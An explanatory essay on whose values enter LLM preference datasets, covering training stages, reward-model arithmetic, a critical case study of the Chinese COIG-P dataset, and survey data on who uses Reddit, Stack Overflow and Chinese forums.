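# Whose preferences are encoded when alignment data comes from exam questions and web forums

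## What is a preference dataset, and where can people's values enter it?

A preference dataset is a collection of questions or requests, called *prompts*, each with at least two answers and a label that marks the better one. Two answers to the same prompt, together with the label, form a *preference pair*. Developers use these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to answer the way people prefer.

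Many prompts, and some of the labels, come from web forums such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and the Chinese site Zhihu, or from school, university and civil-service exams. The people who post or vote on forums or write exams are not a random sample of humanity. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that a sample differs from the population because of who or what gets into it. A model trained on such material may pick up tastes and values that many of its users don't share. How much it picks up depends on how training uses the data and on who produced each part of it.

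### How training uses the data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. This makes it good at continuing text but unreliable at following requests, so developers add further training stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages behind InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built before ChatGPT.

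Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, with no bad answers for contrast. For InstructGPT, this training set held about 13,000 prompts, and paid workers wrote most of the examples.

The contrast comes from comparisons, in which workers ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs, drawn from 33,000 prompts, to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single score, higher for answers the workers would probably prefer. In the last stage, *preference optimization*, the main model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version limited the damage from errors in the scores.

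A small amount of data had a large effect. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method that needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Developers can also use the same pairs twice. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used the chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ran DPO on the full pairs. The fine-tuning stage may have most of the effect on the model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set their positions on contested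 topics, while later preference optimization rarely changed them.

### Asking, answering, judging and filtering

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p, rA, rB, y) = Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | rA, rB, p)

Here p is the prompt, rA and rB are the two answers, and y is the label, which is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. The vertical bar means "given". Pr(p) describes which prompts appear and how often, Pr(rA, rB | p) describes which answers appear for a given prompt, and Pr(y | rA, rB, p) describes which answer wins, given the prompt and both answers. People or models do the asking, answering and judging that these three factors describe.

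Filtering is a fourth role, but it has no factor in the product above because it can act on finished rows. If k is the chance that a given row survives the filter, the probability distribution of the rows that reach training is that product multiplied by k, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are 100 labels on whether an adult child should move out, 70 for "move out" and 30 for "stay". If a filter deletes half of the rows where "stay" won, 70 labels for "move out" and 15 for "stay" remain. The share for moving out rises from 70% to 82%, even though no judge has changed a vote.

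The same everyday question shows how freely the population can change from role to role:

| Role | One population | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A 26-year-old on an American forum who feels late in leaving home | An exam board that sets an essay on what grown children owe their parents |
| Answering | Forum users writing from their own experience | A language model that produces two versions of the same cautious advice |
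| Judging | Students who have just left home | Parents who expect to share a house with their children |
| Filtering | Engineers who drop family questions as too personal | Engineers who keep only pairs where one answer won by a wide margin |

Real datasets mix populations in this way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and for much of the project those customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The model generated the answers to be compared. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, judged them without seeing the context in which a customer had asked. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so they did some of the judging too. They also chose the contractors partly for agreeing with them on a trial task.

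That last choice could have produced an unusually like-minded panel, though the evidence for this is weak. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the screening test, and its members preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened group did. But both groups came from the same vendors, so we can't infer much from the comparison about people outside that labour market. The researchers describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people rather than to "human values" in general.

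In some preference datasets, nobody judges the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes 200,000 prompts for which the developers took one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model of the same family. A rule marked the strong model's answer as better every time. Roughly 41,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, so ordinary users wrote some of the prompts but had no say in the labels. The labels favor any habits of tone or opinion that distinguish the strong model from the weak one, along with its better reasoning. The same team also filtered its fine-tuning examples to remove, among other things, reasoning that showed an excess of "Chinese political values", which may be sensible but is still a choice the team made about values.

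### What a dataset can and cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A *measurable preference* is a difference between the paired answers that the dataset could reveal a preference about. An *expressed preference* is a feature of answers that predicts which one the judges marked as better. Developers can look for measurable preferences before they collect any labels, because these differences depend only on the answers.

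Suppose both answers to the 26-year-old recommend moving out, and one of them adds a budget. A judge who thinks children should live at home until they marry can still pick one, but the dataset then records only the judge's view on budgets, not their view on moving out. Adding more judges who share their view on moving out wouldn't help.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model produces only secular replies, votes between them can't reveal this difference. To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, and most of the answers varied along one of two dimensions from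 cross-national values research: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered in the secular, self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the participants' scores.

The same clustering appears in datasets. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, the set contained a traditional answer in only 15% of cases on average, and a security-minded one in 30%. Asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently produce the missing answers but mostly didn't by default. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge sorted the answers by value, and on answers with known values it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on language and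 dimension.

Bhatia and colleagues found the same shortage of contrast in standard preference datasets, where chosen and rejected answers often took nearly identical positions on contested topics. When they built pairs of answers that deliberately differed in values, preference optimization did shift the models. So the weak effect of that stage seems to come at least partly from the standard pairs.

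The gap is more complete for questions that nobody asked. If no prompt in the dataset concerns living with one's parents, Pr(p) is zero for all such prompts, and the dataset can't record any judge's view on the subject. The trained model will still answer questions about it, but by extrapolating from choices people made about other subjects.

Expressed preferences need a different kind of care because they are correlations. If answers that recommend moving out also happen to be longer, judges who like long answers will appear to favour moving out. Movva and colleagues therefore adjust for length, and they caution that a feature can predict the label without being the reason for the judge's choice. A model in training can learn the correlation whether or not the feature influenced the judge.

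### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, makes the probability of a choice depend on the scores like this:

P(A preferred to B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The predicted choices depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 3 and 2 lead to the same predictions as scores of 103 and 102. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

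Say 70% of judges prefer answer A, "move out", to answer B, "stay and save". Writing d for the gap rA − rB, training minimizes

−0.7 · ln σ(d) − 0.3 · ln(1 − σ(d)),

which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of 0, and the filter that cut the "stay" rows in half would have stretched the gap to ln(70/15), about 1.54.

The 0.85 gap does not identify the 70% who pick A. They might be the younger judges, the richer ones, or those from a particular country. There may also be no camps, with every judge nearly indifferent and picking A seven times in ten, which would produce the same gap. In practice, the records contain even less information. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeler, so the reward model had to learn a split like this from different people's verdicts on different prompts.

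Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the judgments but is not an input to the reward model. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. When asked for feedback, most applicants prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training then steers the chatbot away from the subject, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

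They also prove that, with ample data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the pooled scores rank answers by *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other answers. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose we add a third answer, C, "stay and hand your wages to your parents", and 60% of judges rank the answers A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 60 to 40, an average of 60%. Answer B loses to A but beats C every time, so it averages 70% and scores highest. Without C in the dataset, A would have won. Whoever supplies the answers can therefore change which one wins without changing any judge's mind. Judges can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

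### Where the labels have come from

The sources of preference data have overlapped in time, and none has displaced the others. Researchers were already paying people to compare texts in 2019 and 2020, mostly for narrow tasks such as summarizing. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia edits before turning to much smaller sets of more specific judgments. InstructGPT used contractors' judgments in 2022. By the end of that year researchers were also using AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of a person. Votes from chatbot users, who choose between two answers on public sites such as Arena, came later. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent test sets for reward models, with labels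 from upvote counts, majority votes of human annotators and AI judges. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, but that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown. Single datasets also commonly mix sources, as in COIG-P, a Chinese dataset that draws on both exams and forums.

Price explains much of the move to AI judges. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, while a pair written and judged by models costs one to two cents, depending on the task. It is less clear whether the cheaper labels record the same preferences. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that an AI judge picked the same answer as the human voter on 68% of 155,577 pairs from Arena, compared with 50% expected by chance. People disagree with each other too. In a small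 check by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summaries, and an AI judge agreed with each of them at broadly similar rates. But similar rates can hide different patterns. Two people may differ at random, while an AI judge that always leans the same way on family or religion would overrule the same group of people each time.

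## Who made the choices in a dataset built from exams and forums?

In April 2025, the non-profit research community Multimodal Art Projection and its partner 2077AI released COIG-P, a dataset of about a million Chinese preference pairs. The prompts came from web forums, a civil-service exam and existing datasets. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren et al., 2025) presents the dataset as a way to align models with human values. But language models wrote all the answers and picked the better one in each pair, so forum users and examiners influenced only the prompts.

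*COIG-P* (2026), a revised paper by Wu, Ren and colleagues, reports the same number of prompts but describes several steps differently, including some that affect whose choices the data contains.

### From question to preference pair

The COIG-P team crawled questions from two question-and-answer sites, Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, and from Baidu Tieba, a network of discussion boards. They added questions from the Chinese Administrative Aptitude Test, which applicants for civil-service jobs take, and from nine open datasets, translating English prompts into Chinese. Some of the nine contain olympiad problems or IQ tests, so the civil-service test is not the only source of exam-style questions. COIG-P uses only the forum users' questions, not their answers or votes.

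The team used a program called SentenceBERT to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, and randomly deleted one of any two whose similarity exceeded 0.85. This keeps the dataset varied, but it also discards information about how often people ask each question. If 500 Tieba users ask in nearly the same words whether to leave their parents' home, this step removes almost all of their posts and gives the remaining one the same weight as a question only one person asked.

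Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then scored the prompts out of 10. According to the 2025 version, the scores were based on whether a typical user might ask the question, and the team discarded prompts that scored below 5. According to the 2026 version, they were based on harmlessness, usefulness and correctness, and the pass mark was 6. Both versions end with 92,784 prompts, so they presumably describe the same step, and at least one description is incomplete.

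The two criteria could favour different people. Forum questions are often vague, and under the 2026 version's scoring instructions, vague questions score 5 or 6, while only clear questions that are deep or challenging score 9 or 10. A worried, rambling post about leaving home would score 5 or 6, right at the cut-off.

Fifteen models answered each prompt, ten from Chinese developers and five from American ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT).

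Eight of the same fifteen models, five Chinese and three American, judged the answers using instructions that the researchers wrote. For chat prompts, the judges were to give harmful answers a 1 and score the rest on how helpful, correct and complete they were. The instructions give no guidance on contested matters such as what grown children owe their parents, so if two answers on that subject are equally clear and complete, only the judge's own leanings can separate them.

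According to the 2026 version, the team drew one of the eight models at random for each prompt, so GPT-4o might have made the choice for one family question and the Chinese model GLM-4 for the next. The 2025 version could be read as describing a panel of all eight.

The choice of judge affects which answer is preferred. The team built a test of 1,040 pairs from the dataset, using only pairs where a postgraduate student agreed with the original label. GPT-4o picked the labelled answer 87% of the time and Claude 3.5 picked it 74% of the time. The gap was largest for continuing a novel, at 91% against 70%, where taste presumably matters most.

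The team kept a pair only if the two scores were far enough apart. The gap had to exceed 2 points in the 2025 version and be at least 2 in the 2026 version, a difference that matters if the scores are whole numbers. Both rules remove close calls, so if a judge gives "move out" and "stay with your parents" 8 points each, the dataset records nothing about the choice between them. If the judge favours one by enough, the dataset records the judge's leaning as a human preference. Differences in plain quality, such as a wrong fact or a muddled explanation, will probably pass the filter far more easily than differences in values that a judge regards as legitimate.

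People were involved again at the end, when two postgraduates familiar with language technology (three, according to the 2026 version) checked a sample of 240 pairs, 40 from each domain. They judged whether the chosen answer was correct and whether it fitted human preferences better than the rejected one. They accepted 218 pairs (90.83%), with acceptance ranging from 85% in maths to 95% in chat and code.

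That is decent evidence that most labels aren't absurd, but weaker evidence about values, because the checkers were few and similar to one another, the filter had already removed the close calls, and the question named the chosen answer, which invites agreement. The sample for each domain is also small. With 34 of 40 maths pairs accepted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

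One of the published maths examples has a wrong label. The problem concerns groups of three elements that each straddle two parts of a set, but the chosen proof limits their number by counting the groups that lie entirely inside one part, which the problem rules out. The rejected answer is also bad because it opens with an example that breaks the problem's conditions, so a model trained on this pair would learn to prefer one faulty proof to another.

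### How a question gains or loses weight

The team counted prompts and pairs in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | Share of prompts | Pairs | Share of pairs | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37,323 | 40.2% | 702,398 | 69.8% | 18.8 |
| Maths | 27,259 | 29.4% | 155,872 | 15.5% | 5.7 |
| Logic | 8,816 | 9.5% | 54,617 | 5.4% | 6.2 |
| Code | 7,774 | 8.4% | 40,213 | 4.0% | 5.2 |
| Novel continuation | 6,682 | 7.2% | 34,483 | 3.4% | 5.2 |
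| Role-play | 4,930 | 5.3% | 19,363 | 1.9% | 3.9 |

Chat supplies 40% of the prompts but 70% of the pairs, while the share of maths falls by almost half. The reason is that a domain's share of the pairs depends on two numbers:

share of pairs = (n · m) / (sum of n · m over all domains)

Here n is the number of prompts in the domain and m is the average number of pairs per prompt. Preference optimization goes through the dataset pair by pair, so a typical chat prompt appears about 19 times in one pass and a typical maths prompt about 6 times. Giving each pair a weight of 1/m would bring chat back to 40%.

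Wu and colleagues attribute the surplus to the relative simplicity of chat prompts. Their procedure also lets the judge affect m. Suppose a judge gives five of the fifteen answers an 8 and the other ten a 5. Each 8 can then be paired with each 5, which makes 5 × 10 = 50 pairs. If all fifteen answers get a 7 or an 8, the prompt yields no pairs. A question whose answers get very different scores can therefore outweigh dozens of questions whose answers get similar scores, regardless of how much people care about any of them.

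The effect on each source's share depends on which source supplied which domain. The 2025 version describes the chat data as coming from users' daily interactions on the internet, which suggests the forums. If every chat prompt came from a forum and every logic prompt from the aptitude test, the forums' share would rise from 40% of prompts to 70% of pairs, and the exam's would fall from 9.5% to 5.4%. But a prompt's domain doesn't reliably show its source. One published chat example, a question about how a voidable contract differs from one whose validity is still pending, could have come from a law student on Zhihu or from an exam paper.

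A larger share of pairs doesn't guarantee a larger effect on the model. A model learns less from nineteen pairs built from one question than from nineteen built from different questions, because much of the content repeats. The team trained the same model separately on each domain and tested it on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language ability. Training on the roughly 700,000 chat pairs raised its score from 4.96 to 4.97 out of 10, while training on the 34,000 pairs about continuing a novel raised it to 5.29. AlignBench mostly measures skill, so the chat pairs could have changed the model's tone or opinions without changing the score.

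### What the benchmark gains show

AlignBench covers eight areas, including maths, logic, writing, role-play and professional knowledge. The team used COIG-P to train five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, and all five improved on AlignBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained the least, at 2% (from 5.90 to 6.02), and a model based on Llama 3 gained the most, at 12% (from 3.83 to 4.30). The strongest of the five got slightly worse at some language tasks, including basic language ability and Chinese understanding.

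GPT-4o scored these results. It had also written some of the answers in COIG-P and was one of the eight judges, so part of the gain may come from models learning to write in ways that GPT-4o rates highly. GPT-4o also gave its own answers the highest score of any model tested, 6.93, though it may well have been the best model in the group.

The team also used AlignBench to choose the 2-point filtering threshold. They trained a model on pairs filtered at different thresholds, using 1,000 prompts, and picked the value with the highest score. They then reported the finished dataset's success on the same benchmark. This probably inflates the results a little, though tuning a single threshold is unlikely to account for a gain of 12%.

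In one published example, a model was asked how Zhihu could become profitable. Before training on COIG-P, it gave a rambling and partly nonsensical paragraph, and afterward it gave a numbered list of six headed points. The second answer is clearly better, but we can't tell from this example whether the change reflects a preference for sense or for numbered lists.

The team also trained one model on each of five older Chinese preference datasets. The model scored 4.96 before this training. Zhihu-RLHF-3k, which draws only on Zhihu, lowered the score to 4.75, and CValues, a dataset about safety and responsibility, lowered it to 3.54. Only ZAKE raised it, to 5.11.

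The comparison table gives COIG-P a score of 5.47, but that row is identical to the results for a different model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The main results give 5.37 for the model named in the comparison. COIG-P still ranks first with the lower score, but its lead over ZAKE shrinks from 0.36 to 0.26. Its lead over the novel continuation pairs alone shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08, which weakens the team's argument that mixing domains works best.

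These comparisons give little evidence about whether forums or AI judges are the better source of preferences, because Zhihu-RLHF-3k has about 3,000 pairs and COIG-P has a million, so size could explain much of the difference. The fall after training on CValues is more informative, since a dataset designed around values made the model do much worse on the benchmark that the team uses to measure alignment with human values. CValues may be badly made, or it may teach a caution that lowers scores in maths and writing. Either way, a high AlignBench score shows that GPT-4o rates a model's answers highly, and the score could rise or fall without any change in how well the model fits the values of Chinese users.

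### Whose values are "human values"?

The first argument for AI judging is scale. Wu and colleagues argue that human labeling takes substantial resources and that inconsistent annotators raise the cost further. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, a million pairs would cost about $1.3 million with human labels, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 if models write and judge them. Wu and colleagues also argue that older Chinese datasets were small and often came from a single site, so human labels had hardly been representative of Chinese preferences.

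The dataset's creators recognize that AI judges can favour answers resembling their own. UltraFeedback, an English dataset that inspired theirs, used a single model to score answers, so they used eight to reduce the bias. They also say they avoided having a model score its own answers, though GPT-4o could still score answers from GPT-3.5, or one Qwen model those from another.

Using several judges helps with quirks that only one of them has, but it can't remove leanings they share. The secular, self-expressive tendency that Zhang and colleagues found across models may be one such leaning.

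In COIG-P, alignment with human values means that eight commercial and open models rated the chosen answers as more helpful, correct and complete, under instructions the researchers wrote. A few postgraduates endorsed about nine in ten of the chosen answers they saw. No sample of Chinese speakers judged the million pairs, so we can't conclude from the dataset that the labels match what the Chinese public prefers.

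That can still be useful, since most people presumably want correct code and clear explanations, and a judge's nationality or upbringing may not matter much for such requests. Using models in place of people could matter more for questions about things like living with one's parents, where the team has the least evidence. Their test set excludes prompts on sensitive topics such as sex and politics.

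In one role-play example from the dataset, the prompt asks the model to speak as Ghost, a criminal, and explain how to keep a crew loyal during a bank robbery. The chosen answer sets out a six-part plan, while the rejected one drifts into commenting on how thorough the plan is. Neither declines to help with the robbery or questions it, so the pair can teach a model to stay in character but can't record anyone's view on whether to write the plan at all.

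Human preferences reach COIG-P indirectly, since developers trained its judges partly on human feedback. It is hard to establish whose feedback that was, because the records for some of the most important judges are closed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document such data, notes that OpenAI described how it chose the prompts for InstructGPT but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

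The preferences in COIG-P can also spread to other datasets. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on COIG-P and offers it as a cheap replacement for large AI judges. It scored 430,000 answers in 40 hours on a single graphics chip. Anyone who labels a new dataset with it will pass on choices made by eight earlier models, even though those models play no part in the new labeling.

### Where the record of sources breaks off

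The published record of where each part of COIG-P came from, and who made or chose it, is too limited to show what forum users contributed. The paper names the three forums and the exam, and its appendix lists the nine open datasets, but neither version gives the number of prompts from any of them. Both versions describe a sample as just a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. From that description, a reader can't separate the Zhihu prompts from the exam prompts, compare their labels, correct their weights or tell which of the eight judges made a given choice.

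The best evidence on how common such gaps are comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of 1,858 fine-tuning and alignment datasets by a volunteer research collective of the same name. The researchers found that developers often combine and repackage datasets until the original sources are lost or little known, and that large collections rarely tally the sources of their text. Volunteers read about 500 papers by hand to recover this information.

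Mahari and colleagues found that 6.2% of the datasets drew on Reddit and 5.6% on exams. Another 7.0% drew on undisclosed web pages. Licences, which state how others may use a dataset, were missing for about 70% of the datasets on the major hosting sites. The researchers reduced that to about 30% by tracing datasets back to their creators, which means that much of the missing information existed but had not been passed on with the data.

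*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a second audit, widened the count to 3,717 text datasets, including ones for preference training. Synthetic text, which is written by models, was growing faster than any other kind, and OpenAI's models were its main source. The most common source listed was "ChatGPT" with no version, at 15% of the synthetic datasets, so even a dataset that names the model behind its text may not identify exactly which model it was. The audit also found that organizations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of all the text. COIG-P is unusual in coming partly from Chinese institutions, but three of its eight judges are American.

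Neither audit measured how often preference datasets record a source for each prompt, so COIG-P's gap may be more or less typical than these figures suggest. Disclosure about models has been getting worse, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The share of downloads that went to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found that only 3 of 41 model releases adequately documented which domains were covered by the text that models learn from before any preference training.

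## Who asks, answers and votes on web forums?

Even a developer who knew that a question came from Reddit wouldn't know who wrote it. Most posts show a username but not the writer's age, education or income, so developers can only infer whose questions and answers a dataset contains from what researchers know about the forum's users. A training set includes posts from only part of a country's population. Some people never visit the forum, and many visitors never post. Readers' votes and moderators' decisions then bury some posts, and the dataset's developers keep only part of what remains.

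For any group, such as college graduates, these steps multiply:

group's share of the kept posts = (s · u · w · k) / (sum of s · u · w · k over all groups)

In this formula, s is the group's share of the population, u is the share of the group that uses the forum, w is the average number of posts each user writes, and k is the chance that a post ends up in the dataset. Census data supply s, and surveys supply u, at least for Americans on Reddit. Researchers have measured how unevenly people post, but they have rarely broken w down by age or education, and k differs from dataset to dataset. These gaps matter because differences between groups in w or k can cancel out differences in u. If graduates are three times as likely as other people to use a forum, but those who use it write a third as many posts each as other users, the two groups produce the same number of posts per head of population.

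### Who uses Reddit?

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 which social media sites they ever use. A quarter said they use Reddit, but the rate varied a great deal between groups:

| Characteristic | Share of each group that ever uses Reddit |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
| Sex | Men: 27%; women: 23% |
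| Education | High school or less: 12%; some college: 27%; college graduates: 36% |
| Income | Under $30,000: 16%; $30,000–69,999: 20%; $70,000–99,999: 27%; $100,000 or more: 36% |
| Party | Republican or leaning Republican: 20%; Democratic or leaning Democratic: 32% |

Age makes the most difference and sex the least. The four-point gap between men and women is not much bigger than sampling error could produce. Because graduates tend to earn more, the education and income gaps overlap, and we can't multiply them to describe a rich graduate.

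These figures are the share of each group that uses Reddit. To judge a dataset we need the reverse, the share of Reddit users who belong to each group, and that also depends on how big the groups are. Census Bureau figures for 2023 put roughly 37% of US adults in the lowest education group, 29% in the middle one and 34% in the highest. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of use, and dividing by the total, gives the make-up of the user base:

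| Education | Share of US adults (s) | Uses Reddit (u) | s · u | Share of adult US users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 37% | 12% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Some college | 29% | 27% | 7.8% | 32% |
| College graduate | 34% | 36% | 12.2% | 50% |

The products add up to just over 24%, close to the 25% the survey found directly, so the census shares and the survey are consistent. Graduates are about a third of American adults but half of the adults on Reddit. People who never went to college are more than a third of American adults but less than a fifth of those on Reddit.

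The same arithmetic applies to age. There are about as many Americans under 30 as over 64, but on Reddit the younger group outnumbers the older one by about six to one. So the 26-year-old who asks whether it's time to leave home reaches many people who have recently moved out and few who are old enough to have watched their children or grandchildren do it.

### How firm are these figures?

Estimates of how many Americans use Reddit differ. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put it at 45% of adults in the summer of 2025. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, put it at 26%, based on a survey for Pew that had ended six weeks earlier. Both survey questions were about whether people ever use the site, so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference.

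Recruitment might explain the difference between the two surveys. For the survey behind the 26% figure, a contractor mailed invitations to a random sample of home addresses, and nearly half of the respondents filled in a paper questionnaire. Verasight also used random addresses, but it recruited part of its panel through text messages and online targeting, which would tend to attract people who spend more time online. The 26% figure therefore looks more trustworthy, although the survey's response rate was only 29%. Gottfried and Park describe how the answers were weighted to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but weighting can't correct the figure if Reddit users are more willing to answer surveys than other people of the same age and education.

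An error in the overall rate of Reddit use doesn't necessarily change the estimated make-up of its users. If every group's true rate were 1.7 times the measured one, graduates would still make up half of users, because the factor cancels out when calculating each group's share. The make-up changes only if a survey misses a larger share of Reddit users in some groups than in others.

The age of the threads is a bigger problem, because this year's survey doesn't describe the people who wrote ten-year-old threads. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, a table of earlier figures, shows that 23% of men and 12% of women used Reddit when 18% of all adults did, which was the level in 2021. At those rates, about 65% of American users were men, compared with about 53% at the 2026 rates. Part of the change could come from a switch in method, since Pew conducted the 2021 survey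 by telephone, but women's use nearly doubled while men's rose by only four points. Askell and colleagues published their Reddit-trained preference models in 2021, so the people behind that data were probably more male than the site's users are now.

### Visitors from outside the United States

American surveys leave out most of Reddit's audience. In the last quarter of 2025, Reddit averaged 121.4 million daily users, of whom 68.9 million, or 57%, were outside the United States. Pew's surveys also exclude anyone under 18. The table of education shares above therefore covers fewer than half of Reddit's daily users. A similar table for users outside the United States would be harder to make, because Reddit's results do not break them down by age, education or country.

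The company's split between logged-in and logged-out users is more useful, because visitors need an account to post or vote. Only 50.7 million of the daily users were logged in, and 55% of those were outside the United States. The other 70.7 million, or 58% of the total, could read but not post or vote. Some of them may be counted twice, because the company counts identifiers rather than individuals, and someone who reads on a phone and a work computer without logging in could have two.

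The two groups can also grow or shrink independently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that daily users reached 130.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that fewer people were arriving from search engines. Reddit warned that its daily total could fall by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year. IT-Times' *Reddit im Fokus* (2026) notes that the number of American users was already falling. People who arrive from a search are presumably less likely than regulars to have an account. So Reddit could lose a tenth of its visitors with little change in who writes and votes, and a dataset built from new threads might look much the same.

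### Regulars differ from occasional visitors

The people who shape Reddit's threads seem to be a more male group than its users as a whole. Men were about 55% of adult American users in 2025, based on Pew Research Center survey figures quoted by JCK, a jewelry trade magazine, which show that 29% of men and 23% of women use the site. Pew's survey counts anyone who has opened Reddit even once as a user, but the people who shape its threads use it more than that. Among Americans who use the site at least several times a week, the polling company Morning Consult found that 63% were men and 42% were millennials, born between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Pew's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) reports that men were 67% of Americans who regularly get news there.

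Regular news readers were less likely to be college graduates than users overall (41% compared with about half). Age may explain some of this, since 39% of the news readers were under 30 and many of them could still be studying. Even if a forum attracts graduates, its most active users may not be graduates.

These groups all differ from the people who post. Someone can read the news on Reddit every morning for years without writing anything.

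### Stack Overflow's survey of itself

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers and the largest in the Stack Exchange network. Its annual survey received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries in 2025, though a country counts even if it has only one respondent. In recent editions, about a fifth of respondents lived in the United States, and around three-quarters described themselves as professional developers. In 2022, before the company dropped its question about gender, about 92% of respondents were men and 5% were women.

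These numbers describe the people who chose to respond. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website, uses the results to track who works on AI. Its methods note, *Stack Overflow Survey*, says that Stack Overflow recruits respondents through messages on its site, blog posts, email lists, banner ads and social media, and that those who answer are likely to be highly engaged members. Someone who found one answer through a search and left would probably never see the invitation.

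The large number of responses doesn't fix this. With a random sample of 49,000 people, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. But suppose that 10% of the site's users are women and that they are half as likely as men to take the survey. The survey would then report

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

women, and it would go on reporting about 5% whether it reached five thousand people or five million. Nobody knows the real response rates of men and women, so the 2022 figure is good evidence that women are a small minority on the site and poor evidence about how small.

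The survey is also aimed at developers, so its findings on occupation partly reflect whom it was meant for. It covers programming, while the Stack Exchange network that Askell and colleagues used also has sites on cooking, parenting and religion. A question about living with one's parents would belong on one of those sites, and the survey has no information about their users.

### What is known about Zhihu, Tieba and Zhidao?

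Much less public information exists about the Chinese forums that supplied prompts for COIG-P. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official statistics, reported about 1.12 billion internet users in the country in mid-2025, roughly 80% of the population. But we can't assume that the users of a particular forum resemble internet users as a whole.

Zhihu's history suggests that its early users were a selected group. The site opened in 2011 by invitation only, and many of its first members worked in technology. It opened registration to everyone in 2013, and its users have since become far more numerous and presumably more ordinary. According to its 2021 prospectus, filed before it sold shares in New York, Zhihu averaged 75.7 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2020. Baidu owns both Tieba and Zhidao, and its annual reports give user numbers for its main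 app but not the age, sex, education or home cities of either forum's users.

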